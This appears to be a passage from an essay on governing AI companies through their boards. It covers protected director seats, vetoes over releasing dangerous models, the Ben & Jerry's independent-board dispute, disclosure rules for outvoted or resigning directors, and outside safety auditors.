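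The rules for these seats belong in the charter, because shareholders can change a Delaware company's bylaws on their own but need the board's approval to change its charter. But seven allies on the board would give that approval. If the outside body has its own class of shares, as at Anthropic and OpenAI, the charter can require that body's consent to any change that would weaken its rights. The consent requirement also has to cover mergers and moves to another state, which could otherwise abolish the seats indirectly.

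The two protected directors would still lose most disputed votes, but they could keep objecting without risking their seats. Anthropic's trust has a stronger position because it appoints four of the seven directors.

### A veto over a few decisions

Suppose the same two directors also have a veto, so that certain decisions need the consent of at least one of them as well as a board majority. If those decisions include releasing a dangerous model, the two directors can block the release even when the board votes 7–2 in favour. Adding allies to the board doesn't help the founder, because the consent must come from one of those two directors. Shareholders can't approve the release by written consent either, since the board and managers decide on releases.

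The list also has to include charter changes, mergers, moves to another state and the sale or licensing of the model. Otherwise the founder could use one of them to escape the veto.

The founder's best remaining option is to keep the decision off the list of those the directors can veto. Managers might classify the model as safe, test it less thoroughly or use it only inside the company. A veto over releases would not prevent harm done during testing, such as the attack on Hugging Face. It also cannot make a company spend more on safety or stop a founder from threatening to resign.

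OpenAI's safety committee comes closest to this design, because it can halt a release that management wants. Anthropic's rules are less clear. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, found no explicit requirement in the prospectus that the company defer to its board on such a release, according to Stokel-Walker.

### What happened at Ben & Jerry's

Outside AI, protected directors with authority over specific matters have been tested at length once, at the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the company in 2000, it agreed to give it a board controlled by independent directors who chose their own successors. The directors could override Unilever to protect the brand's social mission, while Unilever kept control of finances and operations. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) recounts that the two sides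 settled their disputes in private for about two decades.

In July 2021 Ben & Jerry's board announced, over Unilever's objections, that it would not renew the licence of the company that sold the ice cream in Israel. But the next year Unilever gave that company permanent rights to sell it there. A decision about a licence can concern both social mission and operations, and a veto over "dangerous" AI models would invite similar arguments about its scope.

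The owners later got around the directors' protection. Unilever spun off its ice-cream business in December 2025. A week later, Ben & Jerry's introduced nine-year term limits that ousted the board's chair, Anuradha Mittal, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Ben & Jerry’s ousts board chair Mittal as it sets new term limits* (2025). By late January, six of the eight directors had gone, and the two who remained had links to the new parent company and Unilever, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ben & Jerry’s Independent Directors Edged Out in Magnum Feud* (2026). The directors went to court, where the judge let them challenge the new eligibility rules but ruled that they could not sue on the company's behalf over appointments and removals, according to Euronext's *Judge narrows Ben & Jerry's lawsuit*. Protected seats therefore need a clear rule about who can defend them in court.

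Fried and Reiter draw a different lesson. Critics usually worry that such directors will give in to investors, but Fried and Reiter argue that people who answer to nobody may also go too far, harming both the investors and their own mission. They count OpenAI's dismissal of Altman in 2023 as another example. Two cases are little evidence, and nobody knows how safe OpenAI would have been if its directors had done nothing. (Fried was also an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes.)

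Fried prefers Anthropic's design because a large majority of investors could end the trust. In Gioino's *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (2026), Fried predicts that trustees who can lose their posts will back off if investors strongly object. But he was speaking before Anthropic published its prospectus, which apparently lets the founders overrule the trust if employees join them. If the trustees hold back for fear of being overruled, the founders they are supposed to check will benefit.

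### Proposals for AI companies' boards

Several people with experience of boards doubt that any board design is enough. Toner and McCauley (2024), two of the directors who dismissed Altman, concluded that self-governance cannot reliably withstand the pressure for profit, and called for regulation. Strine (2025), the former Delaware judge who decided the Southern Peru case, also stresses outside regulation and warns against letting companies undermine it.

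In November 2026, the AI Now Institute, a research group, published a report by Lévesque comparing the legal structures of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic with the companies' actions. In an announcement of the report in *Coming Soon*, Lévesque (2026) says that structure alone does not make the companies keep their promises to benefit the public. Lévesque expects stock-market listings to further weaken their incentives to do so, but also to give campaigners two new tools, shareholder activism and securities disclosure rules.

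Shareholder activism looks weak at these companies. Founders can outvote other shareholders at four of the five, and OpenAI's investors would not elect its directors even after a listing. Disclosure rules are more promising, because investors can sue a listed company that misleads them about how it oversees safety. But these rules don't stop a company from carrying out a dangerous plan that it has described accurately.

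Lévesque's conclusion that financial interests win every conflict may be too strong. The two release delays that OpenAI's safety committee requested are a possible exception, though their cost to the company is not public.

Fan and Nguyen's *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* discusses a mandatory board committee on security and safety at AI start-ups. The committee could ensure that directors receive test results, but if the founder chose its members, it would have the same weakness as Meta's board.

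Before OpenAI's restructuring, Tech Policy Press' *OpenAI Must Remain Accountable to the Public and Its Charitable Purpose* argued that even directors chosen by a nonprofit may put profit first. It called for a charter that gave the mission absolute priority, and for an independent enforcer with enough money to defend the mission. OpenAI accepted that priority only for safety and security decisions. Not For Private Gain calls this the most important of the 20 concessions that the attorneys general obtained. The agreement also lets California go to court, which might have helped the directors of Ben & Jerry's. But Fried told Gioino that OpenAI might ask the attorneys general to loosen the terms if the terms made a listing difficult.

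Fried and Reiter raise a further objection to voluntary reform. If one company's directors turn down a profitable but dangerous product, a rival without such directors can sell it instead. This is a good reason to apply any requirement to every leading developer. A veto at a single company could still be valuable if that company were well ahead of its rivals, because the delay would give others time to prepare.

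### Directors who lose the vote

Directors who are outvoted 7–2 can still make it harder for a company to hide a danger. If one of them asks whether a new model has helped testers break into a computer network, the managers must answer, refuse or lie, and the minutes can record their response. Delaware's 2025 law mostly limits the company documents shareholders can get before they sue to formal records, so a recorded objection may be the best evidence they get. It also makes it harder for the other directors to say later that they did not know about the danger.

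A director can also resign publicly. If a director of a listed American company leaves over a disagreement about its operations or policies, the company must normally disclose the dispute within four business days and publish any letter the director wrote about it. This rule covers Anthropic, SpaceX, Meta and Alphabet, but not OpenAI until its shares are listed. Warning a regulator is harder, because directors must keep the company's information confidential. It is easiest where the company already has to report the problem, as California's SB 53 requires for serious incidents.

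In China, directors' objections drew the attention of investors and the regulator even when they failed. But Chinese companies must publish these objections, whereas American companies can keep a lost vote secret unless a director resigns. At Meta or SpaceX, the founder would then decide who filled the empty seat.

The opposing argument is that powerless directors make a company look safer than it is. Meta's board cited its "robust independent oversight" as a reason to keep the dual-class structure. It also opposed a shareholder request for a report on how Meta uses data in AI, partly because the board already oversees the subject. In both cases, having independent directors helped Meta argue against giving outsiders more power or information. The oversight may be good, but shareholders have to rely on the board's own account of it. Ellen Aprill, a nonprofit law expert whom Stokel-Walker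 interviewed, makes the same point about AI companies generally, which don't have to publish much about their governance.

Most of Meta's outside investors seem unconvinced that its independent directors constrain the founder, judging by their votes against the dual-class structure. A legislator or customer who follows the company less closely may find a mostly independent board more reassuring. Outvoted directors are more likely to help than to mislead if their objections can reach a regulator, a court or the public. If they can object only in private, the founder gives up little and still benefits from the reassurance their names provide.

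### Technical information and outside auditors

All of this assumes that directors know what to object to. Alphabet's board depends on reports from managers, including a yearly assessment of risks across the company. Its new risk committee, which started in October 2025, met once that year, and Meta's risk and strategy committee, created in June, met twice. Managers at such companies know far more about their models than a director can learn in a few meetings. Duchin and colleagues found that extra outside directors tended to harm performance at companies that are hard to understand, so two more generalists might add little.

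Giving directors more access to company information would help more than improving their attendance at meetings. Alphabet's directors can hire advisers without management's consent, and the risk committee has full access to the company's records and employees. A board could use such powers to hire a few safety researchers who work only for the directors. The researchers could repeat important tests and tell the directors which questions to ask.

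Outside auditors could do some of this work. On 3 December 2026 the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The agreement covers all five companies in the table, but the commitments are voluntary.

How much the auditors help directors will depend on who hires them and who receives their findings. Independent directors already choose the financial auditors. If managers choose the AI auditors, set the scope of their work and edit their reports, the directors will depend on management almost as much as before. Auditors who report directly to independent directors, and meet them without managers present, could warn the directors about a model before its release. The auditors would also need to see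 test results and how the company uses the model internally, not only its written procedures.

Meta already has a similar arrangement for privacy. Under a Federal Trade Commission order, an outside assessor examines its privacy programme every two years, and a committee of independent directors oversees the choice of assessor and reviews the findings. That cycle would be far too slow for AI models, which companies now replace within months. The auditors will also need to be independent of the companies that pay them, as Enron's auditor was not. They may have little to measure the companies against in their first reviews, because the minimum standards for internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors.
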